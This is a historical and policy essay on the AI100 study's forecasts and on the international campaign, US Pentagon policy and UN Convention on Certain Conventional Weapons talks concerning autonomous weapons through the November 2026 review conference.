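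The study covered eight areas of life in a typical North American city up to 2030, including transport, health care and jobs. It recommended that governments acquire more technical expertise and that funders pay for research on fairness, security and privacy. Because it focused on a city, it left out military uses. The standing committee said it did not mean to play them down, but governments had by then been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN for more than two years, and the most prominent study of AI's effects on society gave them no help.

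The programme's second report came out in 2021. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study* said it described a turning point, at which people had to pay attention to everyday uses of AI and to its abuse. The programme also led to the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on the field, as Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Sheila McIlraith, another member of the 2009 panel, now chairs the standing committee, according to AI100.

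### The panel's expectations in 2026

The third report from Horvitz's own programme appeared in November 2026 and provides a reasonable check on his panel. The warning about crime has held up best. In 2009 the panellists knew of no criminal use of the kind they described, but Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports that the new panel regards cybersecurity as a major risk area for AI abuse. The early questions about weapons and liability were also good, and they still lack settled answers, as the bombing of the school in Minab shows. Chatbots that express affection are now ordinary consumer products, so the discussion of machines that feign emotion looks far-sighted.

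The optimism about science was also justified. Smith cites the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry as recognition that AI is transforming research.

The 2009 panel was wrong about the pace of AI development, or at least its picture of graceful progress soon stopped being true. The 2026 panel calls the past five years of development unprecedented and says that few people predicted them. Its members warned that their own report would be "out of date by the time you read it" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Millions of people now routinely use general-purpose AI tools, which did not exist when Stone's panel wrote in 2016. McAllester's first milestone, easy conversation with a computer, was reached within the couple of decades he had mentioned.

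The 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and loss of control is harder to judge. The panel called these outcomes unlikely without saying by when, so the absence of a catastrophe proves little either way. But its report also described scientists' opinion, and that description is now out of date. The 2026 panel concluded that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are emerging. ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of serious dangers, amid a series of statements from AI executives calling for slower development. Executives can overestimate or underestimate the dangers of their own products, but it would be very hard to write about the field's "overall comfort" today. The 2009 panel's request for better ways to verify what complex systems will do needs almost no revision.

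## Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Academics had been raising the subject of autonomous weapons since 2004, but the organisations that normally campaign against weapons did not want to work on it. When the question came up in 2009, many of their senior staff were bemused, and one said, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." They pointed out that the weapons didn't exist yet and that people in war zones faced far more serious threats.

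The political scientist Charli Carpenter opened her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) with the puzzle of why advocacy organisations took up autonomous weapons when they did, and previewed the passage on the blog Duck of Minerva. She wrote that as late as the spring of 2011, no advocacy organisation had the issue formally on its agenda. Two years later, 30 organisations sent people to London for the start of a campaign. Robots had committed no massacre in the meantime, and the sceptics' reasons were nearly as good in 2013 as in 2009.

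### The Red Cross speech and *Losing Humanity*

In September 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the ICRC, gave the keynote speech at a meeting on new weapons in Sanremo, where the roboticists had met seven years earlier. Lawyers Weekly's *Law of war tackled in technological age* (2011) quoted him as saying that the world of new technologies was "neither a virtual world nor science fiction". But his colleague Spoerri, who closed the meeting, described some of the technologies in *Round table on new weapon technologies and IHL* (2011) as "still in the realm of science fiction".

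Kellenberger discussed autonomous weapons after cyberwarfare and drones. He said the main challenge was to make the weapons distinguish civilians from fighters as well as the law requires, which would depend on their sensors and programming. He also asked his audience to consider that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians than existing ones, and he didn't propose a ban. The ICRC asked for new rules much later, as its president did in 2023 (Spoljaric (2023), in *Risks from the unconstrained use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict*).

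On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even if a person supervised it and could override it, when that supervision was too limited to make a difference. It acknowledged that such weapons did not exist yet, but cited predictions that they could within 20 or 30 years.

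Sharkey and Sparrow had already made much of the case, but Human Rights Watch presented it as a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol that Sharkey had quoted requires governments to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Human Rights Watch worried that governments would avoid checking robots properly. American military lawyers had reportedly seen no need to review the armed Predator, because the unarmed drone and the missile had passed separate reviews.

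The report's main example on distinction is a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a robot might see two armed people and a third charging at it. Human Rights Watch also argued that a machine without emotions could not work out people's intentions, because soldiers do so partly by drawing on their own feelings. That inference is doubtful, since a doctor can recognise a kind of pain she has never felt, and a program might learn to recognise fear from faces and voices.

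Human Rights Watch also thought nobody could program a robot in advance to judge whether an attack was proportionate. The usual legal test is whether a reasonable commander would have attacked. A robot aircraft that found an enemy leader in a city would have to weigh his military importance, which might change during the war, against the lives of people nearby, and a school bus might drive into view meanwhile. Human Rights Watch made a similar point about military necessity, the rule that armies may use only the force they need to win. A sentry robot that has shot an intruder once can't easily tell whether he is stunned, badly wounded or pretending, and it may shoot him again.

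The report's broadest legal argument relied on the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause protects people through the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that many people were shocked by the idea of a machine deciding to kill, and that governments should take this into account. The clause applies even to inventions that earlier treaty-makers never imagined, but it is vague, and lawyers disagree about whether it can make a weapon illegal by itself.

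Two further arguments were about compassion. A robot might lawfully shoot a child who points a gun at it, while a soldier might think of his own children and look for another way to respond. And a dictator who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but robots would obey. Arkin's figures on soldiers who mistreated civilians are a fair reply to the first argument, since fear and anger are human emotions too. They weaken the second much less, because it depends only on some soldiers refusing.

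Human Rights Watch largely followed Sparrow on accountability but added that victims would find it hard in practice to sue the manufacturer. They would often be poor people displaced by the war, and they would have to bring the case in a foreign court.

Human Rights Watch wanted autonomous weapons banned before they existed because governments are reluctant to give up weapons they have already paid for. It also asked roboticists to adopt a code of conduct.

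### Lawyers who opposed a ban

Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, published a reply in February 2013 titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Schmitt (2013) praised Human Rights Watch as one of the most sophisticated organisations in the field and said he usually agreed with it on key issues, but not on this one.

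Schmitt mainly objected that the report blurred two rules. One bans weapons that are unlawful in themselves, for instance because nobody can aim them at a military target. The other bans unlawful uses of lawful weapons, such as shooting a prisoner with an ordinary rifle. Schmitt thought autonomous weapons fell under the second rule. He noted that not every battlefield contains civilians, so even a robot that couldn't tell a farmer from a fighter might lawfully attack tanks in an empty desert. Releasing the same robot in a town would itself be a war crime.

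In a longer article, *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) applied this reasoning to accountability and proportionality. They argued that people remain responsible for what the weapon does because someone has to program it and launch it. A commander could judge proportionality before the launch instead of at the moment of firing. They also regarded the Martens clause as a safety net for gaps in the law, and thought such gaps were rare.

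Law professors Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia published a critique on the Lawfare blog a week after *Losing Humanity* came out. They thought a ban would probably fail, and might be a mistake even if it succeeded. They argued that research on machine decision-making was only a couple of decades old, and that machines might identify targets more accurately or need less explosive. They wanted governments to develop common standards gradually and often informally, and urged the United States to be less secretive about its weapons so that others would trust the process.

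Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) replies to twelve objections to a ban on autonomous weapons. One objection was that the weapons could be used where there are no civilians, such as in an empty desert. Human Rights Watch answered that defenders of cluster bombs, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area, had made the same argument, and armies went on to use the bombs in populated places. It also argued that deciding to launch a robot is not the same as deciding to attack, because the situation may have changed by the time the robot fires. In its view, a commander could be held responsible for sending a robot somewhere it obviously didn't belong, but not for an error that nobody could have foreseen. Human Rights Watch also thought informal standards were unlikely to restrain anyone in a war.

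Schmitt was right that existing law doesn't make a weapon unlawful in itself if it has some lawful uses. The reply about cluster bombs is a prediction about how armies behave, not a claim about existing law, but it is well founded and a good reason to write a new law. A complete ban is also simpler to enforce than a rule about where weapons may be used, since nobody has to argue over whether a village counted as a populated area.

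Human Rights Watch was less convincing when it appealed to the precautionary principle. If Anderson and Waxman were right that the machines could spare civilians, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, so caution could be a reason for or against one. Human Rights Watch ultimately argued that a machine should not have power over life and death even if it made better decisions than people do. Better engineering cannot refute this argument, but anyone who relies on it has to accept that a ban might sometimes leave more civilians dead.

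Lawyers still disagree about whether autonomous weapons will ever be able to comply with the laws of war. *Losing Humanity* sides with the scholars who think the weapons never will, whom *Beyond the Ban*, a later law article, calls "techno-pessimists". Heller (2025) takes the other side in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, and doubted that he and his critics would ever agree about the weapons' potential.

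### The campaigners from the landmine treaty

Seven organisations agreed in New York in autumn 2012 to form a coalition against autonomous weapons, probably in October, when disarmament campaigners held a summit in the city. *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), however, dates the meeting to 17 November. On either date, the coalition existed before *Losing Humanity* came out.

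Most of the campaign's leaders had worked together before. Jody Williams had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997 for the campaign to ban landmines. Steve Goose, her husband, ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch. Mary Wareham, who had helped Williams coordinate the landmine campaign, coordinated the new one from Human Rights Watch. Thomas Nash had coordinated the campaign against cluster bombs. In 2011 he and Richard Moyes had founded Article 36, a small British group named after the rule on reviewing weapons.

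Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen list eight members of the steering committee at the launch: Human Rights Watch, Article 36, ICRAC, Mines Action Canada, the Dutch peace group PAX, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and Pugwash. All except ICRAC had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or had leaders who had been.

On 22 April 2013, about 65 campaigners met at Amnesty International's offices in London. Williams reminded them that the landmine campaign had held its first conference in the same city twenty years earlier. Sharkey told them that working with the media since 2007 had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel". The next day, a "friendly" human-shaped robot walked across Parliament Square and handed out bumper stickers with the slogan #bankillerrobots.

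The name, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was deliberately confrontational. Wareham's *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) records that most people in the communications workshop were comfortable with the name and with using "stop" instead of "ban". Campaigners in another workshop noticed that the name made people laugh but also got their attention. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen credit Williams with inventing the term "killer robots", but Sparrow had used it as a title in 2007.

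Goose expected the moral argument to succeed because of what he called the "ugh" factor. He thought most people would recoil from a machine that decides whom to kill, as they had recoiled from lasers designed to blind soldiers. His plan closely followed the landmine campaign. A broad coalition would find a core group of friendly governments, work with the ICRC and UN agencies, and press for a treaty. Campaigners also wanted plenty of research, partly because they thought having more documents than their opponents would help them win the argument.

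Drones were useful and awkward for the campaign. Williams first learned of autonomous weapons while writing an article about drones, and groups that opposed drone strikes, such as CODEPINK and Reprieve, sent people to the conference. "If you think drones are bad consider what comes next," Goose told them. But the campaign did not ask for a ban on drones. Peter Asaro of ICRAC reported a worry that insisting on a human in the loop might make drones look acceptable. The campaigners answered that people could still oppose drones on other grounds, and Wareham promised to be careful with the wording.

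The harder problem was deciding which weapons were acceptable. Moyes said that a person who presses the fire button when a red light comes on isn't contributing much, while highly automatic guns like the Phalanx seemed acceptable. The campaigners agreed that people must control attacks, and Article 36 supplied the phrase "meaningful human control". They put off defining the weapons, since negotiators usually settle definitions last. Nash admitted that his workshop did not always have a "slam-dunk" answer to opposing arguments, including the argument that robots might protect civilians better.

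The coalition grew from 29 member organisations in mid-May 2013 to 51 in 24 countries a year later, and to 160 in 66 countries by May 2020.

### Two explanations of the timing

Carpenter thinks the cause took off because gatekeeper organisations adopted it. The academics had been norm entrepreneurs for years, but governments and other advocacy groups took little notice until the ICRC acknowledged the problem and, above all, Human Rights Watch called for a ban. In her account, nine well-known organisations joined the steering committee within a month of that call.

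Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen put more weight on the people who work in such organisations. They interviewed campaigners and traced their careers and the links between their groups' websites. The treaty against cluster bombs came into force in August 2010, which left experienced campaigners with time and a tested method. Moyes had wanted to take on autonomous weapons as early as 2008, but found little support where he then worked. At Article 36, he and Nash were free to choose their own issues, and on 5 March 2012 it became the first advocacy group to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch began work on its report soon afterwards, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen interpret as an attempt to keep control of the issue.

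Some of the dates support them. A small new group acted before the famous one, and the coalition formed before *Losing Humanity* appeared, so the report can't have prompted it. Kellenberger's speech was also too mild to count as a gatekeeper adopting the cause.

The evidence of rivalry is thinner. Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the subject first appeared at Human Rights Watch in a planning memo of October 2011, which staff passed around for about a year "with no particular urgency". The memo came five months before Article 36 made its call and one month after Kellenberger's speech, which fits Carpenter's account rather well. If the memo did go round for a year, Human Rights Watch was still in no hurry months after Article 36, its supposed rival, had acted.

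Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also claim that ICRAC wanted regulation and the professionals turned this into a ban because banning weapons was what they knew how to do. But ICRAC had already called for a ban in its 2010 Berlin Statement, so the professionals didn't invent the demand, though they may have simplified it.

Many of the same people were already involved in two other campaigns, against nuclear weapons and against the use of explosives in populated areas, so spare time does not explain the choice of target. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, published in World Politics Review, Carpenter asked why campaigners did not choose drones, which the public already cared about, or depleted uranium ammunition, which critics blame for making thousands of people ill. If professional campaigners look for causes that suit their old methods, depleted uranium seems the better choice because it has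 alleged victims.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The network of old colleagues explains who founded the campaign and why it looked so much like the earlier ones. Human Rights Watch's reputation better explains its growth, since Article 36 had made the same demand in March 2012 and nothing comparable followed. Conviction has little place in either explanation. Career records and website links can't show whether a campaigner needs a new project or is horrified by the weapon, and Williams seems to have been sincerely horrified.

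### A poor fit with the old methods

The campaigners' experience may have led them to the wrong strategy. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared the campaign with the successful efforts against landmines and blinding lasers. Sauer was criticising the campaign as an ally, since he is a member of ICRAC.

| | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
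| Visible harm | Lost limbs, with photographs and hospital data | Permanent blindness, which people can easily imagine | No typical injury and no pictures of victims |
| Recognising the weapon | Fairly easy | Fairly easy | Hard, because it may look just like a remote-controlled one |
| Legal principle | Distinction | Unnecessary suffering | Human control, which is less firmly established in law |
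| Leading governments | Canada | Sweden and France | None by 2020 |
| Result | Treaty negotiated outside the UN, 1997 | CCW ban, 1995 | CCW talks without a treaty by 2020 |

According to Rosert and Sauer, the basic problem is that autonomy is a function, not a kind of weapon. Unlike a landmine, which is always the same kind of weapon, an armed drone might fly under remote control in the morning and choose its own targets in the afternoon after an operator changes a setting. They also noted that at least one weapon already in service, an explosive drone called the Harpy, selects and attacks targets without human help. This is awkward for the campaign, which described such weapons as belonging to the future.

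They also objected to the name "killer robots". It attracted reporters, who usually added a picture of the Terminator, but it helped opponents dismiss the subject as speculation. They thought campaigners relied too heavily on the claim that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, because better technology might make that claim false.

They recommended arguing instead that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. They also wanted a treaty that required human control over weapons, so that negotiators would not have to define a forbidden class of machine. The campaign had begun to adopt this second idea by 2019.

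The criticism of the legal argument applies more to *Losing Humanity* than to the speeches in London, where Goose had already put morality first. The appeal to dignity has a weakness too, because killing someone with an artillery shell doesn't respect their dignity either. Campaigners still have to explain why it is worse when a machine makes the choice. A rule requiring human control seems more useful, because it applies to any machine, whatever it looks like. But it doesn't solve the problem of the red light and the button, since negotiators would still have to decide how much control is enough.

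The campaign was also short of money and attention. Laura Boillot, who worked for Article 36 and had earlier directed the campaign against cluster bombs, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that three weapons campaigns were competing for the same limited funds. By their measure, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom was the best-connected member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but in 2017 "nuclear ban negotiations" appeared 228 times on its disarmament website and "killer robots" only 28 times.

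Frustrated campaigners had begun to consider leaving the CCW, as the landmine campaigners had done. Rosert and Sauer thought too few governments backed them for that. By 2020, thirty governments supported a ban, mostly those of poorer countries with little military power. Rosert and Sauer suggested pressing the CCW to decide by majority vote, which its rules allow in theory. The countries most likely to build the weapons could still refuse to join the resulting treaty, much as Russia, China and India stayed out of the landmine talks. However, the landmine treaty has influenced even some governments that never signed it.

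## Autonomous weapons at the Pentagon and the United Nations

The US Department of Defense published *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity*. No other government had announced a policy on such weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The directive was probably not a reply to *Losing Humanity*, since the Pentagon could hardly have drafted, cleared and signed it in two days.

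### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon much as campaigners do, and included weapons that a person watches and can override.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target or a specific group of targets. The machine may still find and rank possible targets, time the shot and home in. The category also includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided the crew fires them so that they will probably find only the chosen target. Whether such a missile counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends as much on the crew's care as on the missile.

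The category and the intended use determine whether a weapon needs approval from senior officials on top of the Pentagon's ordinary procedures.

| Weapon and use | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A person selects the targets | A homing missile | No |
| The machine selects targets under supervision, to defend a crewed base or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack, and doesn't select people | A ship's Phalanx gun | No |
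| The machine uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment | Jamming a radar | No |
| Any other autonomous use | An aircraft that hunts tanks by itself | Yes, twice |
| Cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and unarmed drones | A landmine | Outside the directive |

The Pentagon left out mines, even though a mine also attacks without further human action. It was stricter about drones that lose their radio link. A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle may then attack only targets that a person has already selected. Many drones in Ukraine now work in roughly this way.

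The best-known requirement is that designers of both kinds of weapon leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate them. The Pentagon did not define "appropriate". There is a reasonable case for leaving it undefined, because the right level differs between a gun that has seconds to stop a missile and a drone over a city, but this makes it hard to show that any particular weapon fails the requirement. The requirement also concerns design, so a weapon can meet it even if a hurried commander never exercises the judgement it allows. A separate rule requires commanders and operators to take appropriate care and obey the laws of war.

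Suppose the army wants an aircraft that patrols a front for six hours and attacks any tank it recognises. Before formal development starts, two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, must approve it. They check that the design allows for human judgement, that the aircraft will finish an attack in the time its commander intended or stop and request instructions, and that the engineers have reduced the risk of losing control of it. They also need a plan for realistic tests and a preliminary legal review. Before the army can field the aircraft, the same three officials must check a similar list, with test results and training in place.

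The deputy secretary of defence can waive all of this except the legal review if there is an "urgent military operational need", which is a large exception because such needs arise mostly in wartime.

### A ban, a pause or a permission

Readers disagreed at once about what the Pentagon's directive meant. *Wired* reported that a human would always decide when a robot killed someone. Human Rights Watch saw the policy as in effect a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, which could last up to ten years because the directive would expire in 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a post for ICRAC, Gubrud (2012) called it at first glance "a stony rejection" of a ban, because it presumed that the United States would develop and use these weapons.

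Gubrud's reading fits the text best. No clause forbids a weapon outright, and three signatures are enough to approve one. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, confirmed in a briefing that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and added that it does not cover laboratory work or early prototypes (Breaking Defense, 2023).

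Many people inside the Pentagon believed that department policy banned weapons that could attack without human authorisation, although it legally allowed them after an extra review. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that the policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called him "simply wrong". According to Lawfare, some leaders treated the extra review as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous systems at all, so the policy may have slowed development somewhat.

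The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. Horowitz attributed the timing to a rule that directives need renewal every ten years, and another official called the new text "a clarification, not a major change". The new text clarified which weapons need the senior review and applied the department's ethical principles for AI to weapons that use AI. It also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment, much like the exception that ICRAC had refused in its Berlin Statement. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the old ambiguities, including the phrase about human judgement.

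A bigger change may follow. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would protect American troops and allies from the effects of such a quick revision. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the order came soon after the Pentagon used AI in large operations in Venezuela and Iran, and that Democrats in Congress worried the administration wanted to weaken safety rules and the human role.

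CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new definition should cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. This wider definition is sensible, but it still includes only systems that can act without a person, so it would not have covered the use of Maven before the Minab strike.

Congress may take part of the decision away from the Pentagon. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so that no secretary of defence could remove the requirement by rewriting a directive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the bill also specifies some of what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the armed forces would have to keep records of how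 it selected targets. The bill would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and the House of Representatives' version leaves much more to the Pentagon.

### Two reports to the United Nations

The subject reached the United Nations through officials who investigated unlawful killings. Philip Alston, an Australian law professor, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an unpaid independent expert who reports to governments. His best-known report of 2010 was about targeted killings, including drone strikes. In another report that August, he told the General Assembly that robotic weapons were developing very fast while discussion of the law had barely begun. He asked the secretary-general to bring together soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to advise on the subject,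 but little came of the request.

His successor, the South African lawyer Christof Heyns, devoted a whole report to the question in April 2013. He called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics", a more sober term than "killer robots".

Heyns took the case for the weapons seriously. Like Arkin, he saw advantages in robots that feel no panic or desire for revenge. He added that robots would not torture or rape anyone unless people programmed them to cause suffering, and that they could record their actions, which would help investigators.

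Like Sparrow and Sharkey, he objected that robots might be unable to tell civilians from fighters and that nobody might be responsible for their mistakes. He put more weight than they had on the decision to go to war. A government that expects none of its soldiers to die has less reason to avoid a war, and he feared that low-level fighting could become permanent. Robots might also spread from the battlefield to policing, or help a government to suppress its own people.

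Heyns also asked whether it would be acceptable for robots to kill even if they obeyed the law better than soldiers do. He was inclined to say no, because the decision to take a life should be made by someone who has to think about it and live with it, and a machine can do neither. Human Rights Watch ended up relying on a similar argument. If the machines really would spare civilians, following either argument would mean more civilian deaths.

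Heyns asked each country to declare a moratorium, rather than a ban, on testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using the weapons until governments had agreed on a framework. He did not include basic research. He also wanted an expert panel to report within a year. This was a sensible position for someone unsure how the technology would turn out, since it would be easier to lift a moratorium than to undo an arms race. He commended Directive 3000.09, which he described as a ban unless officials followed certain procedures, and hoped other governments would copy it.

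He presented the report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 30 May 2013, and 20 states spoke. Most had never said anything in public about autonomous weapons. Pakistan, whose territory American drones were bombing at the time, became the first state to call for a ban. Only Britain opposed a moratorium outright. Several others thought arms-control diplomats should handle the subject, and the council did not adopt a moratorium.

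### The first meetings in Geneva

On 15 November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems" at an informal meeting the following May. This was very fast for disarmament diplomacy, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had started only that April. But no government had much reason to object, because France, which proposed and chaired the meeting, asked only for four days of talks with no power to decide anything.

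Arkin and Sharkey debated each other at the meeting in May 2014. Germany chaired two more meetings, each lasting a week, in April 2015 and April 2016, bringing the total to fourteen days of discussion in three years. Diplomats heard from engineers, lawyers and philosophers, and governments that had no policy on autonomous weapons had to start writing one.

Five governments called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2014: Pakistan, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and the Holy See. By December 2016 there were nineteen, many of them in Latin America. None was likely to build advanced autonomous weapons soon, so they would have given up little under a ban. Their support could still have been sincere, because they also had good reason to expect that such weapons would be used against them.

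Britain said that it had no plans to develop fully autonomous weapons and that the laws of war were sufficient without a ban. The statement about its plans was weaker than it sounded, because British military doctrine used "autonomous" only for machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no machine could then do. A weapon could therefore choose its own targets without being autonomous in the British sense. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that this definition differed from those of other governments.

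The United States also opposed a ban and argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate. It offered its own directive as an example of how a government could manage the risks and generally preferred voluntary standards to a treaty. Russia doubted there was anything to regulate, arguing that nobody had a working example of such a weapon, that negotiators couldn't agree on a definition, and that existing law applied anyway.

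China's position was the hardest to interpret. In December 2016 it supported the idea of a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers, which made it look like the great power most sympathetic to the campaign. In 2018, however, it defined the weapons it had in mind as ones that nobody could stop after launch, that killed indiscriminately and that learned in ways exceeding human expectations. An army would have little use for such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it and still build almost anything its engineers were working on.

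### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of the British position. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. The next month Article 36, a small campaign group, asked in a paper what sort of control he meant and demanded meaningful human control over individual attacks.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the philosopher Heather Roff later based the idea on two premises that they thought nearly everyone would accept. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second is that control is inadequate if a person just presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening. People therefore need a better kind of control, and "meaningful" stands for whatever that turns out to be. Moyes and Roff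 suggested that it would require predictable technology, good information about the target and its surroundings, time to intervene, and somebody who is accountable.

The phrase "meaningful human control" suited diplomats because it didn't define what counted as control. Suppose an officer launches a Harpy, an explosive drone, over an area where she expects to find enemy radars. It circles for two hours until a radar switches on, then dives at it. One government could say that she controlled the attack because she chose the area, the time and the kind of target. Another could object that she never saw the radar, which might have been next to a clinic. A third might accept the launch if she could call the drone back. All three could vote for the phrase. Even the narrower wording about "individual attacks" is open to argument, because lawyers can count strikes on several targets as a single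 attack.

The American delegation preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", partly because it thought "control" put too much emphasis on handling the weapon directly. A gunner with full manual control can still use terrible judgment, and an officer can use good judgment in launching a missile that nobody can steer. The distinction is fair, but "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful".

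The vagueness of "meaningful human control" was useful at first, because governments that disagreed about a ban could discuss the phrase instead of how to define a robot, but it was less useful for drafting. The eleven guiding principles that the CCW's members endorsed in 2019 refer to human responsibility and "human-machine interaction", but not to meaningful human control. By late 2024 diplomats were working on a text that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which more or less combined the American phrase with the campaigners'.

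### From talks to a formal group

By December 2016, thousands of AI researchers had signed a July 2015 open letter calling for a ban. That month the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all members, to meet for ten days in 2017. Russia thought the group premature but did not block it. Unlike the earlier meetings, the group had formal status, and it could make recommendations, though only if nobody objected. Its first session was cancelled because several governments had not paid their dues, so it did not meet until November 2017.

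The consensus rule also let any government limit how long the experts met and what they could discuss. Russia insisted on cutting the 2019 sessions from ten days to seven. At the next review conference, in December 2021, a majority wanted to negotiate binding rules, but the members agreed only on ten more days of talks. Russia held up the experts' agenda in March 2022, shortly after it invaded Ukraine. Governments that didn't want a treaty could wait while its supporters had to keep weakening their proposals to get another meeting.

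In 2023 the experts got a somewhat stronger mandate, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, quotes this wording and calls it a "carefully crafted formula". The wording let the experts draft parts of an instrument without saying whether it would be a treaty.

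The General Assembly, where a majority can decide, was more impatient. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. Its resolutions aren't binding, but they showed supporters of a treaty how many they were and gave them another place to meet.

The Geneva talks remained slow. The CCW's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. In March 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned in Reuters' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026) that "we will be overtaken by technological developments". That September the group adopted its final report, after the United States and Russia had considerably weakened the text.

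### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The conference that was supposed to act on the experts' work opened on 16 November 2026. Russia held it up on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted a binding protocol. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028.

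*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the next few days.

| Time | What governments would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain |
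| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text earlier in the week. Jurist reported that the American delegation wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law covered the weapons.

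The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument. Governments will decide only after that whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. They said the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate for a treaty impossible. Their assessment has some merit, because the experts are now tasked with writing the instrument itself instead of formulating elements of one. A protocol also remains possible, which it might not have been if the conference had ended without a decision.

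The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules, regretted that governments had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, said the diluted mandate would delay a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, called it "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

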